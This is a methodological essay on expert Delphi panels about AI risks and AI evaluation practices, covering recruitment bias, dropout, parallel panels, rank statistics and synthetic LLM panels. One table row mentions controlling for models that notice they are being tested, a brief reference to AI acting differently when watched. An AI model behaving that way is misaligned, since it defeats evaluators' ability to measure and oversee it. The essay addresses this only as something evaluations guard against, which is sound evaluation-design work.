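Saeri and colleagues recruited their risk panel by emailing people from a database of conference attendees, authors and referrals, asking participants to nominate colleagues, putting out a public form on which experts could nominate themselves, and approaching people through professional networks. They could track only the first two routes, so it is not known how many people saw the form and didn't respond. They invited 826 experts through those two routes, and 163 (20%) completed the survey. If all 163 are among the 272 panellists, the other 109 (40% of the panel) came through the form and the networks.

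Acceptance rates ranged from about 10% to 55% in the one-off surveys of safety practices and research topics, so a rate of 20% is not unusual. A rate that low leaves a lot of room for bias. Suppose organisers invite 800 experts, half of them very worried about AI and half not. If 25% of the worried experts and 15% of the others accept, the panel has 100 worried members and 60 unworried ones. The overall acceptance rate is 20%, and 62.5% of the panel is worried, compared with 50% of the experts invited.

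There are good reasons to suspect a difference like this. Someone who thinks AI could kill a million people has a strong motive to spend hours answering questions about it, while someone who finds the idea far-fetched may see the exercise as a waste of time. Self-nomination probably widens the difference, since volunteers have to come forward without a personal invitation. Referrals may also widen it, if people nominate colleagues who think as they do. Saeri and colleagues concede that experts who nominate themselves may be more concerned than experts in general. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a one-off survey of 111 AI experts with an estimated response rate of 10%, also suggests that people interested in AI safety may have been more likely to respond than sceptics.

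The entry requirements also affected who was on the panel. Panellists needed either at least two years in a relevant role, such as a job at an AI laboratory or a university post focused on AI governance or risk, or three substantial contributions to research on those subjects. A professor of machine learning who thinks the dangers are exaggerated, and so has never worked on them, would probably not have qualified. The rule is sensible for a study that needs people who know the risks well, but it means the panel doesn't represent AI researchers in general.

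The sample also doesn't represent the world. Saeri and colleagues say that 79% of it came from Europe or North America, but that figure covers only the 211 panellists whose region they recorded. Of those, 17 came from Asia, three from Latin America and the Caribbean, and two from Africa. The true share from Europe or North America could be anywhere from 61% to 84%, depending on where the other 61 panellists live.

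Nine of the 227 panellists with a recorded employer worked for frontier AI companies, which build the most advanced models. Panellists rated about a third of the risks on average, so a typical risk may have had about three raters from these companies. The people most likely to have seen unreleased models therefore had very little influence on the average ratings.

Organisers can check whether worried people were more likely to join. They could ask everyone who declines one question, such as which three risks concern them most, and compare the answers with the panel's. Some would ignore it, but a one-minute question should get more replies than a questionnaire that takes hours. Organisers could also compare the experts they invited with those who nominated themselves. If the self-nominated experts gave much higher chances of catastrophe in the first round, the recruitment route affected the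 result. Finally, organisers could compare people who replied at once with those who needed several reminders, on the assumption that reluctant participants resemble people who refuse.

Saeri and colleagues report none of these comparisons. The 2025 survey divides respondents into academia, industry and AI safety. This stops a large turnout from AI safety organisations from dominating the results, but it can't show whether the sceptics within each group stayed away.

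### Who leaves, and why

Of the 272 people on the risk panel, 214 (79%) finished all three rounds, a loss of about 11% per round. *The COMET Handbook*, a guide for health researchers who choose outcomes for clinical trials, describes a panel of fewer than ten known experts that lost nobody after the first round, and a large study of surgery for oesophageal cancer that lost 15% of its professionals and 17% of its patients between the first two rounds. Saeri and colleagues did well by comparison, especially as many panellists had to give hundreds of numbers. Pre-filled answers made the later rounds quicker. The paper also has more than 180 co-authors outside the core team, many of them panellists, and the prospect of authorship may have encouraged some people to finish.

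Participation can also go back up. For *Ethics of Autonomous AI Clinical Trials* (2026), researchers asked a panel how the ethical principles of medical research apply to trials of AI that screens patients without a specialist's oversight. They invited 24 experts; 14 agreed, and the other ten did not reply or said they had no time. Twelve of the 14 answered the first questionnaire, ten answered the second and 13 came to the final online meeting, so at least three of the people at the meeting had skipped the second questionnaire.

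Their absence still mattered, because panellists rated statements in the second questionnaire, and a statement needed 80% agreement to count as a consensus. If eight of the ten respondents agreed, support among all 14 panellists could have been anywhere from 57% to 86%. The panel also had only one member from the AI industry, so a single absence could have removed that point of view. Hsu and Sandford (2007) point out in *Minimizing Non-Response in The Delphi Process* that such losses can jeopardise a Delphi's validity because panels are often small and qualified people are scarce.

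Methodologists worry most about dissenters dropping out. According to *Using the Delphi Technique to Determine Which Outcomes to Measure*, people with minority opinions may be more likely to leave, so the final round can overstate how much the panel agrees. This is more a suspicion than a measured effect, but it is plausible, since a panellist who learns in every round that hardly anyone shares their view may see little point in continuing. *The Same Instrument, Differently Tuned?* lists lack of time and interest as other possible differences between those who leave and those who stay, and notes that researchers seldom report clearly how their panels changed.

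When organisers ask people why they left, most cite lack of time. In *Beyond the canvas*, a Delphi on how to recognise artistic talent, nine of 120 panellists did not complete the second round. Five cited lack of time, three cited personal reasons and one had lost interest. Nobody mentioned disagreement, though a panellist who was tired of being in the minority might give lack of time as a polite excuse.

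Lack of time can also bias a result if the busiest people have different views from the rest of the panel. For example, engineers at an AI company may be least available just before a major release, and they may know more than other panellists about which safety tests are practical.

The evidence about questionnaire length is better. Gargon, Crew and colleagues (2019), in *Higher number of items associated with significantly lower response rates*, analysed 31 Delphi studies in which health researchers chose outcomes for clinical trials. The response rate, measured as the share of people invited to the second round of voting who completed it, was about 80% or more in 25 of the studies, but as low as 45% in one. It was 1.4 percentage points lower for each additional ten items and four points lower for each additional 50 panellists. The number of rounds was not clearly associated with the response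 rate.

If the same relationship held for the Evals Consensus panel, a list of its 109 sub-items would go with a second-round response about 15 points lower than a list of its 32 practices alone. But individual studies vary too much for this to be a reliable prediction. The study with the longest list, 148 items, kept about 85% of its panellists, while one with nine items kept 52%. Gargon and colleagues also describe their results as possible associations, not proof that long lists drive people away. For example, smaller panels had a better response, but their organisers had usually contacted people directly, and the personal invitation may explain part of the difference.

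Long questionnaires can also lower the quality of the answers from people who stay. At workshops described in *Ensuring young voices are heard in core outcome set development*, young people said a very long list would put them off finishing or make them score the later items less accurately. They recommended about 20 items, or 10 to 15 minutes. Experts may have more patience, but they probably have less spare time. Even a one-off questionnaire can lose people partway through. In the 2025 survey of AI experts, only 87 of the 111 participants reached the final third.

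### How much could the missing people change?

Organisers can calculate how much dropout could have changed a result, even if they know nothing about the people who left. Suppose 80% of the 214 finishers on the risk panel agreed with a statement, which is about 171 people. Support among the original 272 would have been 63% if all 58 leavers had disagreed, and 84% if they had all agreed. So dropout could not have created the majority, but it could have lifted the statement over a 75% threshold.

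The same calculation shows that the invitation stage is the bigger problem. If 80% of the 163 experts who accepted a tracked invitation agreed with the statement, support among all 826 could be anywhere from 16% to 96%. Both extremes are very unlikely, but any narrower range depends on assumptions about the 663 people who did not complete the survey.

Bounds are also less useful for probabilities. If the finishers' estimates of the chance of a catastrophe average 20%, the average for all 272 could be anywhere from 16% to 37%, because each leaver could have given any answer from 0% to 100%. A few leavers with extreme views could therefore shift the average more than many with moderate ones.

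Saeri and colleagues do not explain how they treated the answers of people who left the panel, but the severity ranking seems to include those people's last answers. They report 34 to 163 raters per risk, which matches the number of people in the full panel of 272 who claimed expertise in those fields.

The ranking of top concerns seems to leave out most of the experts who dropped out. Saeri and colleagues say that all 272 experts answered this question, but no whole number of people out of 272 gives 21.6%, one of the published percentages. The percentages for the top five concerns all fit a total of 213, one fewer than the number who finished. If only 213 experts answered, dropout may account for a little of the difference between the two rankings.

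### What organisers can do about it

The most direct check is to compare the first-round answers of people who left with those of people who stayed. *STrengthening the Reporting Of Pharmacogenetic Studies* calculated each participant's average first-round score and plotted leavers against finishers within each stakeholder group. This would reveal leavers who were generally more negative, but it could miss differences in how people rated individual items, because a panellist who gives half the items a 9 and the other half a 1 has the same average as one who gives everything a 5.

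Researchers can avoid this by comparing the groups item by item. *Development of a core outcome set for congenital pulmonary airway malformations* describes a plan to do so with a statistical test. But 24 items and four stakeholder groups would require 96 tests, and about five would show a "significant" difference by chance alone. If only a handful of people leave each group, the tests will also miss most real differences.

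Comparing the jobs of panellists who leave and those who stay is less informative than comparing their answers. In *Delphi consensus of specialist radiologists on imaging criteria for gadolinium contrast use*, 14 of 21 panellists continued after the first round. The researchers compared the two groups' seniority, experience and workload and concluded that the loss had probably not changed the panel much. But all seven who left were consultants, compared with ten of the 14 who stayed, and five of the seven read prostate scans every day, compared with seven of the 14. The panel may have lost some of its busiest specialists, and the comparison doesn't show whether the two groups' opinions differed. Later rounds were fully anonymous, so the researchers could not check who left after that. A random code for each panellist would have let them link the rounds without revealing names.

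Neither AI panel reports a comparison of this kind. Other researchers could make one for the risk panel if its public data include the first-round answers. Even a close match would show only that the people who left began with similar views to those who stayed, not how they would have reacted to the feedback, and the feedback may be why some of them left.

Organisers can also carry answers forward by counting each leaver's last answer in the final result. In the ten-person example, this keeps support at 70%. It also assumes that the leavers would never have changed their minds, although the people who stayed saw new arguments and could revise their answers. If feedback would have persuaded some of the leavers, carrying their answers forward exaggerates the disagreement, so it is best to publish the result both with and without the carried-forward answers. The protocol for *Development of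 a checklist of standard items for processing individual participant data* includes a similar test of whether the chosen items would change if the analysis used only people who answered the first round, only those who answered the second, or only those who answered both.

Weighting gives more influence to the remaining members of a group that has lost people. If five of ten auditors leave, each of the other five counts twice. This works if the auditors who stayed resemble those who left. If the five left because they disagreed with everyone else, weighting doubles the influence of the auditors who didn't disagree. Weighting can also correct for low recruitment, but it gives a few people a lot of influence. For frontier company staff to have a 20% share of the risk panel, each of the nine would have to count about six times as much as anyone else. Somebody would also have to choose the right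 share, and there is no census of AI experts to base it on. Saeri and colleagues applied no such weights to their main results, but they suggest re-weighted sampling for future studies.

It is better to keep people in the first place. One easy step is to invite everyone back even if they have missed a round, as the checklist protocol does. By contrast, under the protocol for *Practice Areas, Skills, and Core Competencies of Advanced Practice Physiotherapists*, only people who complete one round receive the next. Everyone who finishes has therefore received all the feedback, but anyone too busy for one round is removed permanently. This rule would have left the final meeting on medical AI trials with at most ten members instead of 13. The checklist protocol also allows new panellists to join in the second round. They can replace people who have left, but they have no first-round answers to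 compare with their later ones.

The review of Delphis on trial outcomes mentions two other tactics that may make a study look better than it is. One is to invite only people who have already replied to a preliminary message. This raises the completion rate, partly because people who ignore that message aren't counted as dropouts. The other is to name in the publication only those who finish every round or agree to the final statement. Rewarding people for finishing seems harmless, but rewarding them for agreeing gives dissenters a reason to hide their views.

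Shorter lists are probably the most useful precaution, though they can leave out something important. Saeri and colleagues kept all 24 risks but asked panellists to rate only those they knew. Another option is to give each panellist a random third of the list. This also shortens the task, and an item's ratings don't depend on who chose to rate it. But each item gets only a third as many ratings, so this suits a panel of 300 much better than one of 14.

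## Would another group of experts produce the same ranking?

Even a panel that keeps all its members is only one of many the organisers could have recruited. As Schifano and Niederberger point out, Delphi organisers do not select their experts at random or claim that the results are statistically representative. A second group of equally qualified people might rank the same risks or safety practices differently, in which case a regulator who had followed the first ranking would have been relying partly on luck.

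### Four ways to check

One check is to ask the same people the same questions again some months later, to see whether their opinions last. Stability between rounds is weaker evidence, because the rounds are close together and panellists may see or remember their earlier answers. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) reports an expert Delphi in which 87.8% of individual ratings stayed the same between the second and third rounds, but the figure might have been lower after six months. In a field that moves as fast as AI, however, a long gap makes changed ratings harder to interpret. If a panellist rates AI-enabled hacking as a moderate risk in January and a severe one in July, after a major attack, the first rating wasn't necessarily unreliable, because the facts have changed.

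Resampling uses the answers already collected. A computer randomly draws a new panel of the same size from the old one, with some people repeated and others left out, and recalculates the ranking, thousands of times over. With 272 panellists, each draw leaves out about 100. If a risk is in the top five in 95% of the draws, its place there doesn't depend on a handful of people. Saeri and colleagues have made their data public, so other researchers could do this for their 24 AI risks. The top five are so nearly tied that the risk in first place would probably change from draw to draw.

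Resampling can't show how a kind of expert missing from the panel would have rated the items, and it can mislead when an item has very few raters. The top topic in O'Brien and colleagues' survey of AI research had a mean importance of 5.00 from three people, so all three must have given it a 5. Resampling those three ratings always gives a mean of 5.00, so it would show no uncertainty about a score that a fourth rater could have lowered.

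Organisers can also compare subgroups within a panel, such as academics and company staff, to see whether the ranking depends on the mix of members. The comparison should use first-round answers, because by the last round the subgroups have seen the same feedback and influenced each other. It should also separate the level of the ratings from their order. If company staff rate every practice 0.3 points higher than academics do, the two groups disagree about how good the practices are but produce identical rankings.

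The most demanding check uses parallel panels, which are separate panels that rate the same items by the same procedure. Only parallel panels repeat the whole process, including the feedback, which pulls each panel's ratings towards that panel's own starting point. Suppose one panel's ratings are initially spread around 4 and another's around 6. After feedback, the ratings within each panel may be tightly clustered, and each panel will look more certain, but the two will still be two points apart.

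If two panels produce different rankings, the likely reasons depend on how the organisers formed the panels. If they randomly assigned people from one pool, the rankings differ only because of chance and what happened during the rounds. If they recruited one panel in Europe and the other in Asia, or one from companies and the other from universities, the rankings may reflect a real difference of opinion between those populations.

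### How to measure the match

Suppose two panels rank five safety practices. The second panel puts the first panel's items in the positions 2, 1, 3, 5 and 4.

| Practice | First panel | Second panel | Difference | Difference squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 4 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| E | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

Kendall's tau counts pairs. Five items form ten pairs, and the panels agree on the order of eight of them. They disagree only about A and B and about D and E. Tau is the number of agreements minus the number of disagreements, divided by the number of pairs:

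tau = (8 − 2) / 10 = 0.6

Spearman's rho uses the squared differences in position, which add up to 4 here. With n items, the formula is

rho = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − 24 / 120 = 0.8

Both statistics run from −1, for exactly opposite rankings, to 1, for identical ones. The 0.8 and the 0.6 describe the same two rankings on different scales, so the higher figure doesn't indicate better agreement. Neither is very impressive for a list of only five items. Of the 120 possible orders, 14 would give a tau of 0.6 or more, so two panels ranking at random would agree this closely about 12% of the time. With 24 items, a tau of 0.6 would be extremely unlikely to arise by chance.

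A funder with money for two practices would choose A and B under either ranking, but a funder with money for only one would choose A under the first ranking and B under the second. Suppose the second panel had instead put the items in positions 1, 3, 2, 5 and 4. Tau and rho would still be 0.6 and 0.8, but the panels would agree on the top item and disagree on the top two. Anyone who compares rankings should also report how many items the panels share above the cut-off that matters for the decision.

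Rank statistics also count every swap of neighbouring items equally, whether the items' mean ratings differ by 0.01 or one panel rated them a full point apart. When many items are nearly tied, two panels can give almost the same ratings and still produce a low tau, so the differences in mean ratings are worth publishing too.

### Parallel panels in health care

The best evidence comes from medicine, particularly from the RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method, in which panellists rate twice and meet in between. *SEaRCH™ expert panel process* describes the amount of research on this method's reliability and validity as unique among expert panels.

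Shekelle, Kahan and colleagues (1998), in *The Reproducibility of a Method to Identify the Overuse and Underuse of Medical Procedures*, set up three panels of nine experts for coronary revascularisation, which restores blood flow to the heart, and three more for hysterectomy, the removal of the womb. Specialist societies nominated the experts, and the researchers assigned them to panels by stratified random sampling, which keeps the mix of members similar across panels. Each panel rated the same clinical scenarios from 1 to 9 without contact with the others.

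| Judgement | Agreement among the three panels | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Heart procedure inappropriate or not | 94–96% | 0.52 |
| Heart procedure necessary or not | 92–93% | 0.83 |
| Hysterectomy inappropriate or not | 70–88% | 0.51 |

Kappa is the share of the possible agreement beyond chance that the panels achieved. It is 0 if they agree no more often than chance would produce, and 1 if they always agree. The formula is

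kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa can be low even when the percentage agreement is high. Suppose two panels each call 5% of scenarios inappropriate. If they picked those scenarios at random, they would still agree on 90.5% of the list, mostly on scenarios that neither panel picked. An observed agreement of 95% would then give a kappa of only 0.47. This is probably why the heart panels had a much lower kappa for inappropriate procedures than for necessary ones, even though they agreed slightly more often about the inappropriate ones.

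Shekelle and colleagues then applied each panel's criteria to real patients. The share of procedures classed as necessary varied by 20% between panels, and the share classed as inappropriate varied by 100%. The 100% presumably means that one panel's criteria classed twice as many procedures as inappropriate as another's did, although the panels had agreed on most scenarios. A few disputed scenarios can change these shares a lot if many patients fit them.

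The cut-offs make such disputes likely. *SEaRCH™ expert panel process* classes a procedure as inappropriate if its median rating is 1 to 3 without disagreement, and as uncertain if the median is 4 to 6. If nine panellists give the ratings 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 4, 5, 5 and 6, the median is 3. If one of the panellists who gave a 3 had given a 4, the median would be 4 and the procedure would be classed as uncertain instead of inappropriate.

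In this experiment, judgements about which heart procedures were necessary were reproduced well, but those about overuse were reproduced only moderately. Shekelle and colleagues concluded that the criteria may help compare levels of appropriate care between populations but should not by themselves direct an individual patient's care. The equivalent for AI would be to trust a broad group of high-priority practices more than the exact rank of any one of them.

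In *The Delphi technique*, Duffield (1993) gave two panels of nurses the same list of 168 competencies that a first-line nurse manager might need. Each panel kept an item if its mean rating was at least 3.00 ("agree"). The panels made the same decision about 156 items (93%). As with the heart scenarios, this percentage would be less impressive if both panels had kept nearly everything. If each had kept a random 90% of the list, they would have agreed on about 82% of it by chance.

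Duffield's stopping rule offers a better standard of comparison. Under that rule, a panel had reached consensus once no more than 10% of the items crossed the 3.00 line, so up to 16 items could still cross it within a single panel. The two panels differed on only 12, so choosing different experts made no more difference than the rule allowed within one group. But this comparison tested only which items to keep, and two panels can keep the same 150 items while disagreeing completely about which are the most important.

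A third comparison used different experts from a different country. For *Appropriate use criteria for echocardiography in the Netherlands*, nine Dutch cardiologists rated 154 published scenarios for the use of heart ultrasound. Their average answer differed from the original verdict in 24 scenarios, which gives a kappa of about 0.75 by a rough calculation from the published totals. The original verdicts were "inappropriate" in 52 scenarios, "uncertain" in 24 and "appropriate" in 77, and the Dutch figures were 47, 35 and 71. These totals alone would have made the match look closer, because as few as 11 changed verdicts could have produced the difference between them. Similarly, if two AI panels each publish a summary such as "18 of 24 risks above 10%", they may not mean the same 18.

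Two AI safety panels would probably agree with each other less than these results suggest. Doctors who rate heart operations can draw on trials and on thousands of patients, and this shared evidence helps separate panels reach the same answer. Experts estimating the chance of an AI catastrophe have much less evidence, so they have to rely more on personal judgement.

### How the mix of experts changes the ratings

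Hutchings and Raine (2006), in *A systematic review of factors affecting the judgments produced by formal consensus*, examined 22 studies of differences between individuals within groups and 30 that compared two or more groups. They found that people who perform a procedure tend to consider it appropriate more often than people who don't, and that people whose own work is judged by performance criteria are more critical of those criteria. Specialty was the only characteristic with much general evidence behind it. Panels from different countries showed no clear pattern, though this doesn't rule out differences between them. Hutchings and Raine prefer panels that mix specialties because such panels can take account of more points of view.

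Professions can differ in how they rank items as well as in how highly they rate them. In *An experimental study of the influence of individual participant characteristics* (Carpenter, Hutchings and colleagues, 2007), 346 family doctors and mental health professionals in 20 groups rated four treatments on a scale from 1 to 9. For patients with chronic fatigue syndrome, the mental health professionals rated cognitive behavioural therapy about 1.2 points higher than the doctors did, relative to the group's median, while the doctors rated antidepressants about 0.3 points higher. The gap between the two treatments therefore differed by 1.5 points between the professions, so if the mental health professionals rated the therapy one point above antidepressants, the doctors would rate it half a point below them.

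Feedback would have removed only part of such a difference. In the next round, participants moved about 0.3 points towards their group's median for every point they had been from it. Age and sex also affected some ratings, but less than profession did.

AI panels could easily have the same problem. People who build tools for inspecting a model's internal workings may rate those tools the way surgeons rate an operation, and people whose employers would have to pass an audit may rate audits the way hospital doctors rate a performance target. A panel with more tool builders would probably rank inspection tools higher, and one with more people whose employers would be audited might rank audits lower.

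### Has anyone repeated an AI safety ranking?

Searches for Delphi studies on AI found no parallel panel for any AI safety ranking, though they may have missed one. The policy Delphi by Ojanen and colleagues covered some of the same concerns as the 2026 risk panel, but its 29 European experts answered different questions, so its results can't confirm or contradict the risk ranking. The available evidence is indirect and comes from subgroups and from studies that happen to overlap.

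*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* reports a survey in which company staff favoured the listed practices more than any other group did. Schuett and colleagues had taken some of the practices from what companies were already doing or planning, so company staff were partly rating their own procedures. In the Evals Consensus panel, company members reportedly resisted a requirement for outside verification, which fits the finding that people are harder on criteria that apply to themselves. The survey result seems to conflict with that finding, but the difference may depend on whether a practice is already routine or would give outsiders new power.

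The company staff's higher average is also less certain than it looks. Schuett and colleagues tested it by pooling all the ratings, but the 2,285 ratings in the whole survey came from only 51 people, and someone who rates one practice generously is likely to do the same for the next. Carpenter and colleagues criticise this method in health research because treating each rating as independent makes the results look more precise than they are.

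For a ranking, the comparison of single practices matters more. Schuett and colleagues found no significant differences between sectors there, but this is weak evidence of agreement. They rightly corrected for the large number of tests, and with 50 practices the strongest result needs a p-value below 0.001 to count as significant. With 51 people divided into several groups, even a large difference on one practice could fail that test. The researchers published each sector's mean ratings but withheld the data on who worked where to protect anonymity, so others can resample the whole survey but can't check how stable each sector's ranking is.

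### Third-party audits in two surveys

Third-party audits did well in two separate surveys, which is about as close as the field has come to repeating a result. They tied for first place in the 2023 survey, with 98% agreement. In the 2024 survey by Uuk and colleagues, they were one of three measures that did well in both the ratings and the forced choice.

The support above 60% that Uuk and colleagues reported in each risk area can't be compared directly with the earlier 98%, because the two studies asked different questions. Schuett and colleagues asked whether companies should do something, while Uuk and colleagues asked about a measure's effect on particular dangers, such as discrimination or attacks on critical infrastructure. An expert could easily think that every company should have its models audited and still doubt that audits do much about discrimination. The lists also differed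 in length and content, so ranking among the leading measures on one isn't equivalent to tying for first on the other.

The surveys were also not fully independent. Noemi Dreksler co-wrote both, so the two teams probably had similar ideas about which experts to invite and how to describe an audit. Some people may have answered both questionnaires. Reinstein and Pacchiardi (2025), in *Unjournal evaluation of "Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance"*, report that the two evaluators they commissioned thought highly of the earlier survey but considered sampling bias one of its limitations. If the later survey drew on similar networks, it could have reproduced the bias along with the result.

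Experts from these circles supported third-party audits in response to two quite different questions, including one that made them choose. It is still unclear whether audits should rank above, say, incident reporting.

### The institutes' guidance and the Evals Consensus list

In July 2026, a month after the Evals Consensus project published its guidance, NAAIMES published its own, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). NAAIMES is a network of government institutes from ten members, including the EU. Its guidance is for outside evaluators who run existing tests that a computer can mark. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), one aim of agreeing on the guidance was to make different evaluators' results easier to compare.

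Reuel and colleagues print a list of 32 items for a Delphi on evaluation practices. The Evals Consensus panel considered the same number, so this is probably its list or a close draft. The two documents cover much of the same ground:

| Item on the Delphi list | Closest advice from the institutes |
|---|---|
| Define what the evaluation measures | Write a precise working definition in advance |
| Quantify uncertainty | Report standard errors or intervals |
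| Explain how the data are divided | Keep three separate sets of test items |
| Log each run | Keep full logs, with the model version, provider and settings |
| Control for leaked questions, cheating and models that notice they are being tested | Keep questions private, restrict internet access and search transcripts |
| Pilot the evaluation and calibrate baselines | Begin with small runs; consider human or AI baselines |
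| Preregister the design publicly before building the evaluation | Agree and approve the plan before testing |
| Carry out externally verifiable readiness checks | No direct equivalent |

The institutes are more specific on some points, such as how to divide the data. They suggest using two to five items for first experiments, 70–80% of the items for adjusting prompts and settings, and 20–30% for the final result. They advise evaluators not to look at this last group until they have finished adjusting, so that they don't tune the test until it gives a flattering score on questions they have already seen.

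The panel reportedly failed to agree on the practices in the last three rows, which are piloting, preregistration and readiness checks. The institutes recommend small first runs and call preregistration best practice, but their version of preregistration is easier to accept than the one the panel rated. They define it as documenting, reviewing and approving the experiments before work on the model begins, and they don't require anyone to publish the plan. The Delphi item requires a public or otherwise verifiable record made before the evaluation was built.

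The Delphi items also combine several demands. One requires evaluators to pilot the evaluation and calibrate baselines, and another requires them to carry out a prospective analysis, report a plan and pass externally verifiable checks. A panellist who opposed only one part would have had to accept or reject the whole item. A shorter item, like the institutes' advice to start with a small run, might have passed.

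None of this is a replication, because the institutes wrote guidance together instead of rating items anonymously, and neither document contains a ranking to compare. NAAIMES leaves open which practices evaluators with limited resources should put first. In a companion paper that AISI describes, the French institute suggests starting from the decision the evaluation is meant to inform and running light tests before deeper ones. That approach helps evaluators choose practices for one project, but it doesn't give a general order of importance. The guidance also doesn't cover building new evaluations, interpreting results or testing AI agents, so an item's absence doesn't mean the institutes rejected it.

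Some of the overlap has a common origin. The review behind the Delphi list covered UK AISI's work on drawing out a model's full abilities and on long written tasks, and a set of suggestions from RAND. The institutes' guidance refers readers to the same work. AI safety institutes and regulators also formed one of the four groups on the Evals Consensus panel. Agreement between the documents therefore shows that these ideas are well established among people who write about evaluation, but it is much weaker evidence of what a new group would have decided.

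### Can language models serve as a second panel?

Recruiting another hundred experts takes months. *The Human-AI Hybrid Delphi Model* (2025) instead uses a small panel of senior human experts, with AI helping to synthesise what they write. This could make parallel panels quicker to run, since organisers spend a lot of time combining comments. But a small panel's ranking depends more on who happens to be in it, and if one model writes the summaries for both panels, it may give them the same slant and make the panels look more alike than they are.

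A more radical idea is to replace the panellists with synthetic experts, for example by telling a language model to answer first as a regulator, then as a security engineer. Organisers could run such a panel in an afternoon and repeat it as often as they liked. But getting the same ranking every time would show only that the model is consistent, and it could be making the same errors each time.

Adding more synthetic experts from the same model helps little, because they tend to make the same mistakes. When n judges have errors with an average correlation of r, their mean is about as informative as that of n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent judges. With a correlation of 0.9, 100 judges are about as informative as 1.1 independent ones. Human experts also share mistakes, since they read the same papers and attend the same conferences. Even at a correlation of 0.1, 100 of them would be about as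 informative as nine independent judges.

A synthetic panel can also produce a different ranking when it is run again. The institutes warn that a model's outputs vary even at the setting meant to remove randomness, and that different providers may serve the same model with significantly different abilities. Organisers would need to record the exact model, provider and instructions, and report how much the ranking changed when they altered each.

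Matching the typical expert answer wouldn't be enough either. In the Delphi from *How AI Systems Think About Education*, the experts reached consensus on all seven items about how learning works but on none of the four about emotional dimensions, where the median was 7 and the interquartile range was 3. A model that answered 7 every time would match the median but wouldn't show that the experts were divided. A model trained on text from after June 2026 could also reproduce the ranking by Saeri and colleagues because it was in the training data, and that would look like independent support.

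To find out whether synthetic experts can stand in for people, researchers would have to compare them with a new human panel whose results the model could not have seen. They would also need a second human panel to show how close a match to expect. If the two human panels had a tau of 0.7 with each other and the model had a tau of 0.65 with each of them, the model might be a useful substitute for some purposes. Until somebody does this, it is safer to use synthetic experts before the first round, to find ambiguous items and test different wordings.

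### Designing a proper replication

The cheapest way to replicate a ranking is to split the next large panel in two. Saeri and colleagues recruited 272 people. The organisers of a study that size could randomly divide each stakeholder group between two panels of 136, for little more than the cost of preparing separate feedback. Each panel's margins of error would be about 40% wider than those of a single panel of 272, but the organisers could recover most of the lost precision by combining the first-round answers.

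Both panels would have to use the same items, definitions and scale, and run in the same weeks so that news doesn't reach only one of them. Each panel would see only its own ratings and comments. The people who summarise the comments should follow the same written instructions and not see the other panel's results. Every panellist should rate either the whole list or a random part of it, so that the comparison doesn't depend on who chose which items.

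The organisers should decide beforehand what would count as a successful replication. They shouldn't require an identical order, because no realistic panel can settle the order of risks that are nearly tied. Suppose the difference between one expert's ratings of two risks typically varies by about one point from person to person. A panel would then need roughly 3,100 members to have an 80% chance of detecting an average gap of 0.05 points, but only about 125 for a gap of 0.25 points. A panel of 136 can therefore separate risks that are a quarter of a point apart.

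A better test is whether the panels put the same items in broad groups, such as the top five. Two random top fives from a list of 24 would share about one item on average, and three or more only about 4% of the time. The organisers might require at least four shared items, and publish tau and the difference between the panels' mean ratings of each item, with its margin of error.

Organizers should compare the two panels' rankings after the first round and again after the last. If the rankings already differ after the first round, the likely reason is chance in who was recruited. If they match at first and then diverge, the cause is probably the feedback, perhaps because one panel had a persuasive member or a better summary. Asking both panels again some months later would also show whether individual opinions last.

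It would also be worth comparing the decisions that follow from each panel's ratings, as the medical researchers did. *Reproducibility of measures of overuse of cataract surgery by three physician panels* applied three panels' ratings of 2,894 scenarios to the records of actual operations. An AI funder could similarly divide the same imaginary budget according to each panel's ranking. If 80% of the money went to the same projects, the remaining differences in order might not matter much.

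A third panel could then come from a different population, such as machine-learning researchers who don't work on AI risk, or experts from Asia, Africa and Latin America, few of whom were on the 2026 panel. The two matched panels would show how much disagreement to expect from chance alone. If the third panel's ranking differed from theirs by much more than that, the organisers should publish it separately instead of averaging it with the others.
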